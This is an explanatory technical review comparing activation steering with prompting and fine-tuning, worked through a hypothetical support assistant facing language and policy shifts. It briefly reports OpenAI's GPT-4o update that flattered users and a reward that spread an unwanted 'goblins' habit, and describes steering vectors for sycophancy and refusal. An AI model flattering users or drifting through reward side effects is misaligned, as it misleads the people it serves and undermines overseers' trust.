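# Activation steering as a substitute for fine-tuning when conditions change

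## Three ways to change how a deployed model behaves

Activation steering changes a large language model's behavior by altering the numbers it computes while it runs. The operator leaves the trained model as it is and adds something, usually a fixed list of numbers, to its intermediate results each time it processes text. Interpretability researchers first used such interventions to find out how models work inside. More recently, they and others have used them to control tone, truthfulness, refusal and other behavior. Two older methods of changing behavior are prompting, which changes the text that goes into the model, and fine-tuning, which trains the model further to change its weights, the numbers it learned in training.

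Suppose a company fine-tunes a customer-support assistant on English questions paired with good answers, tests it in English and deploys it. Some months later, customers in new markets start writing in Spanish, Bengali and Telugu. Around the same time, the company starts requiring the assistant to express uncertainty more often, because it has been guessing at refund deadlines. The model wasn't prepared for either change, so the company can rewrite the prompt, train the model again or steer its activations. Which will work depends on where each acts inside the model.

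### From text to the next token

The model in question is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one in a table. That vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the running vector that every later layer reads and adds to. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the two blocks in each layer. The attention block gathers information from the current and earlier tokens, so that the vector for "it" can take in what "it" refers to. The feed-forward block then transforms each token's vector separately. Both blocks add their output to the stream and do not overwrite it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the update for one token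 in a line:

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + (attention output at layer ℓ) + (feed-forward output at layer ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the token's activation after layer ℓ. After the last layer, L, the model rescales the vector (LN, for layer normalization) and multiplies it by a matrix W_U that has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each possible next token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

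p(next token) = softmax(W_U · LN(h_L))

The model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure. When the assistant answers "You have 30 days", it has done this once for each token.

All customers share the same weights, but the model computes new activations for each request. A change to the weights therefore lasts until someone replaces them, while a change to the activations ends as soon as the operator stops applying it.

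### Where each method acts

*AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy et al., 2026), which presents IBM's open-source toolkit for controlling language models, sorts methods by whether they act on the input, the structure (weights and architecture), the state (activations and attention) or the output (the procedure that picks tokens from the probabilities). Prompting acts on the input, fine-tuning on the structure and activation steering on the state. Output methods, such as banning certain words, are a fourth option, but a crude one for a policy about uncertainty.

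**Prompting** means changing the model's behavior through its input text. The company could use the system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede each conversation, to tell the assistant to reply in the customer's language and to say when it is unsure. It could also include a few worked examples, which is known as in-context learning. The extra tokens pass through the same layers as the question, and the attention blocks carry information from them into the activations of later tokens.

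**Fine-tuning** is most often supervised. The company collects questions and the answers it wants, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights in small steps to make those answers more likely. Developers often follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Adjusting every weight of a large model is expensive, so many operators use LoRA. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains an addition to it, ΔW = BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. B's width equals A's height, and this number is the rank, r. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, and LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 65,536. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reported that on GPT-3 it trained up to 10,000 times fewer parameters than full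 fine-tuning, needed a third of the memory, and added no delay when the model runs. The operator can store the small matrices separately and detach them later, so in practice LoRA is much closer to steering than the term "fine-tuning" suggests.

**Activation steering** adds a steering vector, scaled by a steering strength, to the residual stream at one or more layers. For the new policy, the company might compute a vector from the difference between the model's activations on hedged answers and on confident ones.

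All three methods change activations. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, started from this fact and measured how LoRA moves the activations of 18 models on 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks. Most of the movement was the same for every input. They then trained only one constant vector per layer and reached a mean accuracy of 0.746, against 0.745 for LoRA and 0.620 for the untouched model. This is a strong reason to take steering seriously as a substitute for fine-tuning. But these vectors were trained on task data, not derived with little computation from contrasting examples. They were also tested on the same tasks they were trained for, whereas the assistant's questions and instructions have both changed.

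### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs or requirements a method was built on and those it encounters in use. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) writes it as p_train ≠ p_test and separates covariate shift from concept shift. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs p(x) changes, but the correct output y for each input x stays the same. In concept shift, p(y|x) changes, so the correct output for a given input is different. It helps operators to divide concept shift further by whether the model already has what it needs to produce the new answer.

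**New inputs.** The Telugu questions are a covariate shift because the language changes but the refund rules don't. Another survey, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), counts a change of language among the severe cases, in which performance "can degrade abruptly". The effect was milder in controlled training experiments. *English is Not All You Need* (Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2026) reports 220 fine-tuning runs on five models of up to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were mathematics problems and API calling, where the model must choose the right software function and fill in its arguments, much as a support assistant does to look up an order. Fine-tuning in almost any language improved performance in all the languages tested. Adding the language being tested to the English data raised accuracy on API calls by a median of 9.27% over English alone, compared with 3.38% for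 adding some other language. Transfer was weakest for low-resource languages far from those in the training data. On this evidence, the assistant will probably cope with Spanish and do worse in Telugu.

Inputs can also drift within one language. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, trained 81 models on real user prompts from particular periods, user groups or places. Across 192 settings, they used a judge model to compare each model's answers with those of an "oracle" model trained on prompts like those in the test. The models facing shifted prompts lost 73% of the comparisons on average, a figure that measures how often the judge preferred the oracle's answer, not by how much. Results varied widely with the type of shift. Models facing prompts from a later period lost 44% of comparisons and won 37%, while models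 facing prompts from another place lost 88% and won about 1%. Some of the larger gaps may arise because heavy users often send near-copies of one template, which may also have been in an oracle's training data. The study was meant to cover English prompts only, so it offers little guidance on the assistant's new languages.

**New desired behavior.** The uncertainty policy is a concept shift, because a question that called for "30 days" yesterday now calls for "I believe it is 30 days, but please check your order confirmation". *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* suggests that such shifts may require relearning the task, for instance by fine-tuning. That seems too pessimistic here, because the model can already express doubt and only has to do it more often.

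There is some direct evidence that a vector can do this. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) describes steering a model with an "ambiguity" vector while it answered a question about when the current Dalai Lama was born. Without steering, the model called the question unambiguous. With the vector added, it replied that the phrasing could be slightly ambiguous because different people have held the title, even though the question specified the current one. This is a single example, but it illustrates the risk for the company. The company's policy is to express doubt where it is warranted, and a vector that raises doubt on every question will also make the model hedge when the answer is plain.

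**New facts or skills.** Suppose the company also extends its refund period to 45 days. The right answer changes again, but this time the model doesn't know the new period. A prompt can state it, and fine-tuning can teach it, given enough examples. An ordinary steering vector is poorly suited to this, because it strengthens or weakens something the model already represents, and the model has no representation of this company's 45-day period. Gröger and colleagues tested a similar case with rules that no model could have seen before, a letter cipher and an arbitrary lookup table. When they reduced a trained LoRA to its constant part, it kept 74% of its gain on these rules, compared with 88% on traits such as answering in a given persona. But a constant vector that they trained directly on such a rule did as well as LoRA, so the limit is not absolute.

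The company's two problems also interact, because it needs the uncertainty vector to work on Telugu questions but will most likely compute it from English examples.

### Why an operator might want a quick, reversible change

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. According to the company's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night, which softened much of the effect, and on Monday it began to restore the previous model, which took around 24 hours. OpenAI already had the old weights, so an operator who has to train new ones will wait longer.

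In a less serious case, OpenAI had no good older version to return to. Its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins, and training of GPT-5.5 had begun before anyone found the cause, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The company added an instruction to its coding tool's prompt telling the model to stop, and published a command that lets users remove the instruction.

Both emergency fixes were prompts, so being faster than fine-tuning is not enough to justify steering for the support company. Steering has to offer something that a new line in the system prompt does not, such as a strength the company can adjust by degrees, or an effect that holds when customers phrase things in unexpected ways.

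### Criteria for comparing the methods

Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, argue that steering deserves a place beside fine-tuning and prompting as a method of adaptation, and they propose eight criteria for comparing them:

- Reliability: stable behavior across repeated trials and similar inputs, within the domain the method was built for.
- Generalization: the effect carries over to settings absent from training.
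- Specificity: the intended behavior changes and little else does.
- Compute efficiency: low cost in training and in running.
- Data efficiency: the method works with few or noisy examples.
- Composability: several changes combine without interfering.
- Usability: people can apply and evaluate the method easily.
- Reversibility: the operator can undo or adjust the change without lasting effects.

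The ratings cover three families of steering methods. Difference-based methods subtract the average activations on one set of examples from those on a contrasting set, optimization-based methods train the intervention, and dictionary-based methods pick a direction from a large learned set of features. A plus means studies commonly demonstrate the property, a minus means they regularly report a limitation, and a zero means the evidence is mixed, thin or dependent on the task.

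| Criterion | Prompting | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Steering: difference | Steering: optimization | Steering: dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0 | + | + | + | + | 0 |
| Generalization | 0 | + | + | 0 | + | + |
| Specificity | 0 | − | 0 | + | + | + |
| Compute efficiency | + | − | + | + | 0 | − |
| Data efficiency | + | − | 0 | + | 0 | − |
| Composability | + | − | + | 0 | 0 | 0 |
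| Usability | + | − | − | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversibility | + | − | + | + | + | + |

Ostermann and colleagues based the ratings on earlier papers, not a new experiment, and call them "indicative rather than definitive". Several need careful interpretation. Difference-based steering gets a plus for reliability, but that rating is based on tests with inputs like those used to build the vector, so the support company can't rely on it for Telugu. The relevant rating is the zero for generalization, which reflects mixed results on unfamiliar prompts.

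The specificity row is more contentious because it ranks every kind of steering above prompting. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured both on the same models and found that no steering method beat a good prompt on the balance of effect and side effects. The minus for full fine-tuning looks better founded. OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a reward that applied only under one optional "Nerdy" personality, yet the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate when that personality was off.

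The methods differ less in reversibility than one might expect. Prompting, LoRA and all three kinds of steering get a plus. Full fine-tuning gets a minus because reversing it supposedly requires retraining from the base model, but OpenAI did it in about a day by redeploying weights it had kept. For an operator who archives old versions, the objection is only that full fine-tuning is slow to reverse.

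The list omits auditability, meaning how well someone other than the operator can establish which change was in force when the model gave a particular answer, and what that change does. Ostermann and colleagues include some transparency during analysis in their definition of usability, but that concerns the person applying the method. In discussing risks, they acknowledge that steering can be switched on and off while the model runs and that this complicates attribution and accountability. Suppose a customer complains in June about an answer the assistant gave in March. If the company had fine-tuned the model, an investigator could ask for the March weights and test them. If it had changed the prompt, the investigator could read it, provided the company kept a copy. If it had used steering, the investigator would need the vector, the layer, the strength and a record of whether steering was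 on for that request, and still couldn't tell what the vector does just by reading its few thousand numbers.

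## How a steering vector is made and applied

A steering vector is a list of a few thousand numbers, usually made by subtracting one set of a model's activations from another. For the support company's uncertainty policy, it is the activations on hedged answers minus those on confident ones.

Researchers were editing activations long before they tried this on chatbots. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) mention image generators in which a shift along one direction put a smile on a face. Earlier methods for language models needed either a separate classifier for each attribute or a new round of optimization for each vector. The paper's method, Activation Addition, needs only two prompts. Turner and colleagues ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added the difference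 to the activations of a new prompt. The unsteered model completed "I hate you because" with an insult, while the steered model continued with "you are so beautiful".

*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), which had appeared two months earlier, used labelled question-and-answer pairs to find a direction associated with true statements. It then shifted activations along that direction in selected attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. Later that year, Zou and colleagues published *Representation Engineering*, which developed a range of techniques for finding such directions and steering with them. In December, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) replaced Turner's single pair of prompts with hundreds of pairs, because vectors from one pair were noisy and did not work consistently. Contrastive activation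 addition (CAA) is now a common baseline for newer methods.

### Contrastive activation addition, step by step

Suppose the support company wants a vector for its new uncertainty policy. It first writes a few hundred questions, each with two possible answers marked (A) and (B). For "How long do I have to return a coat?", one answer is "You have 30 days" and the other adds the doubt that the policy requires. The company then turns each question into two texts that are identical except for the final letter, which selects the hedged answer in one and the confident answer in the other.

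Panickssery and colleagues found they could always separate the activations by whether the text ended in "A" or "B". If the hedged answer were always (B), the vector would partly encode the letter B, so the company should vary its letter from question to question.

Next it runs every text through the model and saves the activation at the final letter, at every layer. The model doesn't write anything at this stage and no weights change. For each layer, the company then averages the differences:

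v = (1/N) · Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Here N is the number of pairs, hᵢ⁺ is the activation on the hedged version of pair i, and hᵢ⁻ is the activation on the confident version. The result is the same as subtracting one mean from the other. Real activations have thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. If the mean is (2, 1, 0) for the hedged versions and (0, 1, 1) for the confident ones, then

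v = (2, 1, 0) − (0, 1, 1) = (2, 0, −1)

The middle entry is zero because both means had the same value there. In the real case, anything the two versions share, such as the topic of coats and refunds, should cancel out in the same way.

The company now has one candidate vector per layer and has to pick a layer. Panickssery and colleagues added and subtracted the vector at each layer in turn and measured how far the answers moved on 50 held-out questions. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has 32 layers, the effect peaked around layer 13 for behaviors as different as refusal and sycophancy. In their plots of the activations, texts showing a behavior began to separate from texts showing its opposite about a third of the way through the layers, and for refusal this happened quite suddenly, between layers 9 and 10. Before the separation, a vector has little difference to capture, and well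 after it, presumably too few layers remain to act on the change. The best layer differs between models and topics. Turner and colleagues' vector for talk about weddings worked best at layer 6 of GPT-2-XL, which has 48.

Finally, the company picks a steering strength α and, while the model writes its answer, replaces the activation h at the chosen layer:

h ← h + αv

With α = 0.5, an activation of (1, 1, 1) becomes (1, 1, 1) + (1, 0, −0.5) = (2, 1, 0.5), and the later layers compute from this new value. A negative α steers the model away from the behavior. Panickssery and colleagues tested a sycophancy vector by asking Llama 2 about eating only dessert for every meal. At a strength of 2, the output endorsed the diet as a great idea, and at −2 it declined to recommend the diet. Larger strengths reduced the quality of the text.

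The operator also chooses which tokens to add the vector to. CAA adds αv at every token after the user's prompt, while Activation Addition adds its vector only near the start of the prompt. Through attention, changing one token's activations also affects the tokens that follow. *ReFT* (2024) defines an intervention as a function, a set of token positions and a layer. An investigator who had the company's vector, layer and strength from March but not the token positions might not be able to reproduce the answer.

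### Choosing how hard to push

A strength of α = 0.5 can be a large or small push, depending on the length of the activation it is applied to. In the toy case, the push αv = (1, 0, −0.5) has length √1.25 ≈ 1.12 and the activation h has length √3 ≈ 1.73, so the push is about 0.65 times as long as the activation. If a typical activation at a deeper layer were (10, 10, 10), the same α and v would give a ratio of only 0.065, and the company would need α = 5 to restore the ratio to 0.65.

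Differences like this do occur. According to *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), the length of the residual stream varies considerably with depth and between model families, so one α can be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. The paper therefore builds the ratio into the formula:

h ← h + α‖h‖v̂

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the current activation and v̂ is v rescaled to length 1, so α = 0.65 means the same relative push at every layer. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) uses an ordinary α but also reports the ratio, measured against the average activation length at that layer. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of steering methods, instead multiplies a chosen factor by the largest value the concept reaches along the vector. An operator therefore can't expect an α copied from one paper to give the same push on another model.

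Two steering vectors of the same relative size can still have very different effects. Raj found that behavior vectors changed the target behavior far more than random vectors of equal length. So even with a sensible ratio, the operator has to find a good strength by trial, usually by generating answers at a range of strengths and having people or a judge model score them. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) point out in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* that this is slow. Tuning a separate strength for each layer would multiply the work, so operators who steer at many layers tend to use one α for all of them.

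Raj used a stricter procedure, in four steps:

1. Scan all layers at strengths of −1 and 1.
2. Try nine strengths between −2 and 2 at the nine layers around the best one, and fix the layer.
3. Choose the strength with the largest effect on the behavior that keeps losses on three tests of general ability within a set budget, allowing for sampling error.
4. Freeze everything and test on new questions.

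When the allowed loss was one percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen settings kept their effect and stayed within that limit on the new questions, compared with 72.7% when it was three points. Some of the failures may be noise, since a loss of under one point is hard to confirm with 1,500 or fewer questions per test. Still, a company that raises α to the highest value its own tests allow should expect to exceed the allowed loss on new questions.

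### Other ways to find the direction

Averaging is the simplest way to get v, but an operator can also train a linear probe, a classifier that predicts from an activation whether a concept is present, and use the probe's weights as the vector. In *AxBench* the probe detected concepts about as well as the difference of means but steered less than half as well, so a direction that works for detecting a concept isn't necessarily good for steering.

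Steering with a sparse autoencoder doesn't require paired examples. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary. Each feature has its own direction, and another language model writes a label for it. The company would look for a feature labelled something like "expressions of doubt" and add its direction to h, as before. This only works if someone has already trained a dictionary for that model and the labels are good. Wu and colleagues found that the labels favored individual words over abstract ideas, and partly blamed the labels for the features' poor steering in *AxBench*. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes *AxBench*'s ranking of sparse autoencoders and argues that they can outperform simple baselines.

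The operator can also learn the vector by gradient descent, as in fine-tuning, except that training adjusts v and leaves the model's weights frozen. This plain form gave the weakest steering in *AxBench*. ReFT-r1, which *AxBench* introduced, did much better by training one vector both to detect the concept and to produce it. The trained vector goes into the usual formula, h + αv.

RePS, the method that Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, changes the training target. It uses two answers to the same question, one with the concept and one without. When α is positive, training makes the answer with the concept more likely than the other. For suppression it does the reverse, after removing from h whatever lies along v:

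h ← h − (max(0, h·v) / ‖v‖²) · v

In the toy case, removing the component along v turns both the original activation (1, 1, 1) and the steered one (2, 1, 0.5) into (0.6, 1, 1.2). Subtracting a fixed αv would have moved both by the same amount, even if they had no component along v. An earlier preference-based method kept the steered model close to the original. RePS drops that constraint because the original model is bound to assign low probability to an answer that mentions apple trees in response to a programming question.

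LoReFT, the main method in *ReFT*, moves activations to a target instead of shifting them by a fixed amount:

h ← h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The rows of R are a small number of directions, r. Rh gives the activation's current values along these directions, and the formula replaces them with Wh + b, the values learned in training. For example, if r = 1, R = (1, 0, 0), W = 0 and b = 2, then (1, 1, 1) and (5, 1, 1) both become (2, 1, 1). R, W and b are all learned, so this method has more parameters to train than a single vector. For an activation of 4,096 entries, *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) counts 4,097 trained numbers for a steering vector and about 32,800 for LoReFT with r = 4.

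*AxBench* classifies LoReFT as fine-tuning, and Hsu and colleagues do the same with a simpler variant, DiReFT. Both methods change activations and leave the weights alone, so they are steering in the sense used for CAA. The distinction is not sharp, since *ReFT* describes DiReFT as LoRA applied directly to activations, but it means that some papers' finding that fine-tuning beats steering is partly a finding that one way of changing activations beats another.

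### Letting the strength depend on the input

With a fixed α, the company's vector pushes as hard on "You have" as on "30 days", though only the second is worth doubting. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, looked at whether prompts work in the same uniform way. They ran a model on the same answer with and without an instruction in the prompt and subtracted the activations, which gave the push that the instruction exerts on each token. It was strong on some tokens and nearly absent on others. Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), imitates this pattern:

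h ← h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · v

The middle term is a gate that computes each token's steering strength from that token's activation. With the toy v, α = 1, w = (0, 1, 0) and b = −0.5, the gate is 0.5 for h = (1, 1, 1) and the result is (2, 1, 0.5), as before. For h = (1, 0, 1), the gate is zero and the activation is unchanged.

To train w, b and v, Heyman and Vandeputte prompt the model with an instruction to show the behavior, and can discard answers that a judge model rates as incoherent or off target. They then fit w, b and v so that the model produces similar activations, or the same answers, without the instruction. The company could in principle convert a system prompt that makes the assistant hedge properly into steering this way. The conversion assumes that the instruction acts mainly along one direction, which Heyman and Vandeputte acknowledge isn't true of every instruction.

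Hsu and colleagues' contextual linear steering keeps an existing direction and trains only the gate, which replaces α with c·[h, 1], a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant. For most of their 11 tasks, they extracted the direction from 200 labelled prompts and trained the gate on ten example answers. Gradient descent on those answers replaces the slow search for α. On several tasks the gate could steer even along a random direction, though generally less well, so the direction's label may not account for all of the effect. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) puts such gates at every layer, because later layers can compensate for a change made earlier. This also means the operator no longer has to choose a layer.

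A gate can also control whether steering is applied at all. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier at each layer to tell unwanted text from neutral text. The classifier's probability sets the blend between the original activation and the steered one, so the gate works with any steering method. *FineSteer* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) decides once per question whether to steer. It also mixes a new vector for each question from a bank of prototypes, on the theory that different failures need different corrections.

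The evidence for this kind of gate is mixed. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues found that theirs reduced toxic text with less loss of the model's usefulness. Hsu and colleagues tried the same gate on their 11 tasks and found it no better than a fixed strength. The difference may be due to the choice of tasks. Most inputs don't lead to toxic text, so a gate can distinguish those that do, but Hsu and colleagues scored each task only on prompts that called for steering. The support company's policy looks more like the toxicity case, because only some answers deserve doubt.

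### Generating the intervention from a description

All the trained methods so far need a new round of training for each new behavior. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network, called a hypernetwork, to turn a written description, such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax", into a vector. The simplest version produces one vector per description. The best version also takes in the model's activations on the current question, so the vector changes from question to question. The hypernetwork starts as a copy of the steered model with some later layers removed and is trained on about 16,000 descriptions.

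FLAS, which Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) present in *Beyond Steering Vector*, generates a path instead of a single vector. It moves the activation in N steps and computes a new direction at each one:

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) · u(hₖ, tₖ, c)

Here u is the trained network, c is the description, tₖ = kT/N is the activation's position along the path, and T corresponds to α. Jin and colleagues use N = 3 and T = 2. If u output the same vector v every time, the three steps of ⅔v would add up to 2v, which is ordinary steering with α = 2. In practice the paths curve and differ from token to token. The curve seems to matter, since using a single step lowered the score on unfamiliar descriptions from 1.015 to 0.837 out of 2.

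With either method, the company could type "expresses doubt about dates it cannot confirm" and get an intervention without writing any pairs, but someone first has to train the network for that particular model. FLAS trains 97.6 million parameters for a model with 2 billion, and 255 million for one with 9 billion.

### Which methods need training

Only some steering methods change a model without training it, though advocates often present steering in general this way. Yang and colleagues sort the methods partly on this basis, into optimization-free, directly optimized and hypernetwork-based methods.

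| Method | Change to h | What has to be trained | What a new behavior requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | αv, the same for every input | Nothing | Contrasting pairs |
| Sparse autoencoder | α times a feature's direction | The autoencoder, once per model | A feature with a suitable label |
| ReFT-r1, RePS | αv | v | Example answers and training |
| LoReFT | Moves h to target values along r directions | R, W and b | Example answers and training |
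| PSR | v, with a strength for each token | v, w and b | A prompt that works, and training |
| Contextual linear steering | v, with a strength for each token | The gate c | Labelled prompts, a few example answers and training |
| HyperSteer, FLAS | A vector or path from a description | A network, once per model | A written description |

Yang and colleagues classify sparse autoencoders as optimization-free, which is true only if the operator can download one that is already trained. CAA and Activation Addition use no gradient descent, but Turner and colleagues still tuned the layer and the strength by trial and error. The support company will spend less time on the subtraction than on finding an α at which the assistant hedges on refund deadlines but not on the company's phone number.

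## What steering can and cannot reproduce of fine-tuning and prompting

If the right change to a model's activations could always imitate fine-tuning and prompting, the support company could meet every new requirement by steering. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined this mathematically for fine-tuning in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, comparing how small changes to the activations and to the weights affect a layer's output.

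### Small changes to activations and weights

The feed-forward blocks of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models are gated. Two matrices, W_g and W_u, each multiply the incoming activation h. One of the products passes through a fixed nonlinear function φ, and the block then multiplies the two together entry by entry (⊙). A third matrix, W_d, turns the result, m, into a vector that fits the residual stream:

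m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)

output = W_d m

Suppose the operator changes h by a small amount Δh. To first order, which means ignoring terms that contain the square of the change, the output changes by

W_d [ φ′(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h) ⊙ (W_g Δh) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u Δh) ]

where φ′ is the slope of φ. If the operator leaves h alone and fine-tunes the three matrices by small amounts, the output changes by

(ΔW_d) m + W_d [ φ′(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h) ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (ΔW_u h) ]

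The bracketed parts have the same form. Steering reproduces the second bracket if W_g Δh is close to (ΔW_g)h and W_u Δh is close to (ΔW_u)h. The term (ΔW_d)m has no counterpart in the steering formula.

Even the matching part holds only if Δh varies with the input, as an example with single numbers in place of matrices shows. If W_g, W_u and W_d all equal 1 and φ leaves positive numbers unchanged, the output for h = 2 is 4. Raising W_g and W_u by 0.05 each adds about 0.4 to the output, and so does raising h by 0.1. For h = 1, however, the same weight change adds about 0.1, while raising h by 0.1 adds about 0.2. Δh has to be 0.05 times h to match the weight change in both cases, but the support company's vector is the same for every input.

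*Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, Adila and Cooper's plainer account of the same work, concludes that matching the leftover term from before the block is very hard and perhaps impossible. "Impossible" is probably too strong. W_d normally has many more columns than rows, so for any single token, some Δh is likely to give the right output. But the operator would need a different Δh for each token, and some might be too large for the first-order formula to hold.

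### Intervening after the whole layer

The simplest way around the leftover term is to intervene after W_d, where a vector added to the feed-forward block's output can supply (ΔW_d)m directly. But the layer's output also includes the incoming residual stream and whatever the attention block added to it, and fine-tuning can change those too. In a small Llama model, Adila and colleagues found that the feed-forward output was 40% to 70% as large as the whole layer's output. They infer that steering at this point covers at most 70% of what fine-tuning changes. This inference is rough because they measured the size of the output, not the size of the change.

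They therefore recommend intervening on the residual stream at the end of the layer, after both blocks have added their outputs. The choice of site makes no difference for a fixed vector v, since x + (y + v) equals (x + y) + v. It matters when the intervention computes its change from the activation, because at the end of the layer that activation also reflects what the attention block gathered from other tokens. The later site isn't always better, because a linear intervention can't always separate the parts once the model has added them together.

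To find out what steering could do at best, Adila and colleagues define an "oracle":

δh = h_FT − h_base

For a given input, h_FT is the fine-tuned model's activation, h_base is the original model's activation, and δh = h_FT − h_base. Adding δh to h_base gives h_FT, so the steered model matches the fine-tuned one exactly. This is impractical because computing δh requires the fine-tuned model. But it shows that steering can reproduce any fine-tuning if the change to the activation can be any function of the input, so what matters is how simple that function can be.

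Adila and Cooper found, encouragingly, that the oracle's vectors lay close to a small subspace. But when they replaced the oracle with the best linear function of h, the resulting output probabilities were about as far from the fine-tuned model's as ReFT's were, or slightly further. They then trained interventions directly on the tasks instead of trying to imitate the oracle.

### How close trained interventions come

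The trained version adds a small linear function of the activation at the end of every layer:

h ← h + W₂W₁h

The matrix W₁ reduces the activation to a few numbers, eight in the main tests, and the matrix W₂ expands them to full size. Adila and colleagues trained these matrices on six tasks for four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks covered reading comprehension, commonsense and science questions, mathematics, and ListOps, in which the model evaluates long nested lists of operations. Average accuracy was within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning, although the method trained only about 0.04% as many parameters.

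The comparison with LoRA is more mixed. On the two smallest models, steering did better than LoRA, which fell about two points short of full fine-tuning. On Qwen 3 4B, LoRA did better, averaging 0.8 points above full fine-tuning while steering averaged 0.9 below. In a reinforcement learning test, steering raised a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's score on grade-school mathematics problems from 10.2% to 84.7%, compared with 81.5% for LoRA.

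These results are good evidence for steering, but not for the kind the support company has in mind. W₂W₁h differs for every token, and training its matrices takes example answers and gradient descent. Adila and colleagues also trained a single fixed vector per layer, which scored on average 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning, depending on the model. On ListOps with Qwen 3 4B, the fixed vectors fell 11.8 points short, compared with 3.1 for the matrices. Gröger and colleagues found no such gap between fixed vectors and LoRA on their reasoning and knowledge tasks, so the need for an input-dependent change seems to vary a good deal by task.

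These figures, like Gröger and colleagues', come from the tasks the interventions were trained for, and Adila and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study distribution shift in depth. Their derivation also assumes small changes, but an operator who wants a strong effect may well choose a large α.

### Functions that only one method can express

Adila and colleagues also give an example in which steering and fine-tuning can't replace each other. Take a layer whose output has two coordinates. The input x is a single number, and the layer turns it into

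(x + F(x), 0)

where F(x) is x when x is positive and zero otherwise. The first x comes straight through the residual stream, and F(x) stands for what the feed-forward block computes. Fine-tuning W_d can put any amount of F(x) into either coordinate, but it can't touch the x that comes through the residual stream:

(x + α₁F(x), α₂F(x))

Linear steering at the end of the layer can only rescale the sum:

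(β₁(x + F(x)), β₂(x + F(x)))

Looking at the first coordinate for x = 1 and x = −1, where the original layer gives 2 and −1, makes the difference concrete:

| Desired function | At x = 1 | At x = −1 | Fine-tuning W_d | Linear steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + 3F(x) | 4 | −1 | Yes, α₁ = 3 | No |
| 2x + 2F(x) | 4 | −2 | No | Yes, β₁ = 2 |
| 2x + F(x) | 3 | −2 | No | No |

The function in the last row requires both methods: fine-tuning first halves F(x), and steering then doubles the sum.

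The example is deliberately narrow. A nonlinear intervention could treat positive and negative values differently and produce all three functions. Fine-tuning normally changes W_g and W_u as well, and in a real model, other layers can make up for what one layer can't do. Training steering and LoRA together brought modest gains. On a reading comprehension task with Llama-3.2-1B, the combination scored 88.5%, compared with 84.7% for LoRA at rank 8 and 86.2% for steering alone. But LoRA at rank 16 scored 88.4% with about as many parameters as the combination, so most of the gain may come from training more parameters.

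### Fine-tuning that acted like a steering vector

The mathematics doesn't show how much of this flexibility fine-tuning uses. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found cases where it used very little. In out-of-context reasoning, a model fine-tuned on scattered pieces of evidence draws a conclusion that none of the training texts states. In one task, the researchers replaced a city's name with a code such as "City 12345", trained Gemma 3 12B on its distance and direction from other cities, and tested whether the model could name the city and answer other questions about it. In another, they hid a simple function, such as 3x + 2, behind a random six-letter name.

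On these two tasks, LoRA on every layer failed the test almost completely, while LoRA on a single well-chosen layer did better. The researchers then compared the vectors that the single-layer LoRA added to the activations at 40 tokens, 20 from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of the vectors lay along one line, so the LoRA was adding much the same direction whatever the text was about.

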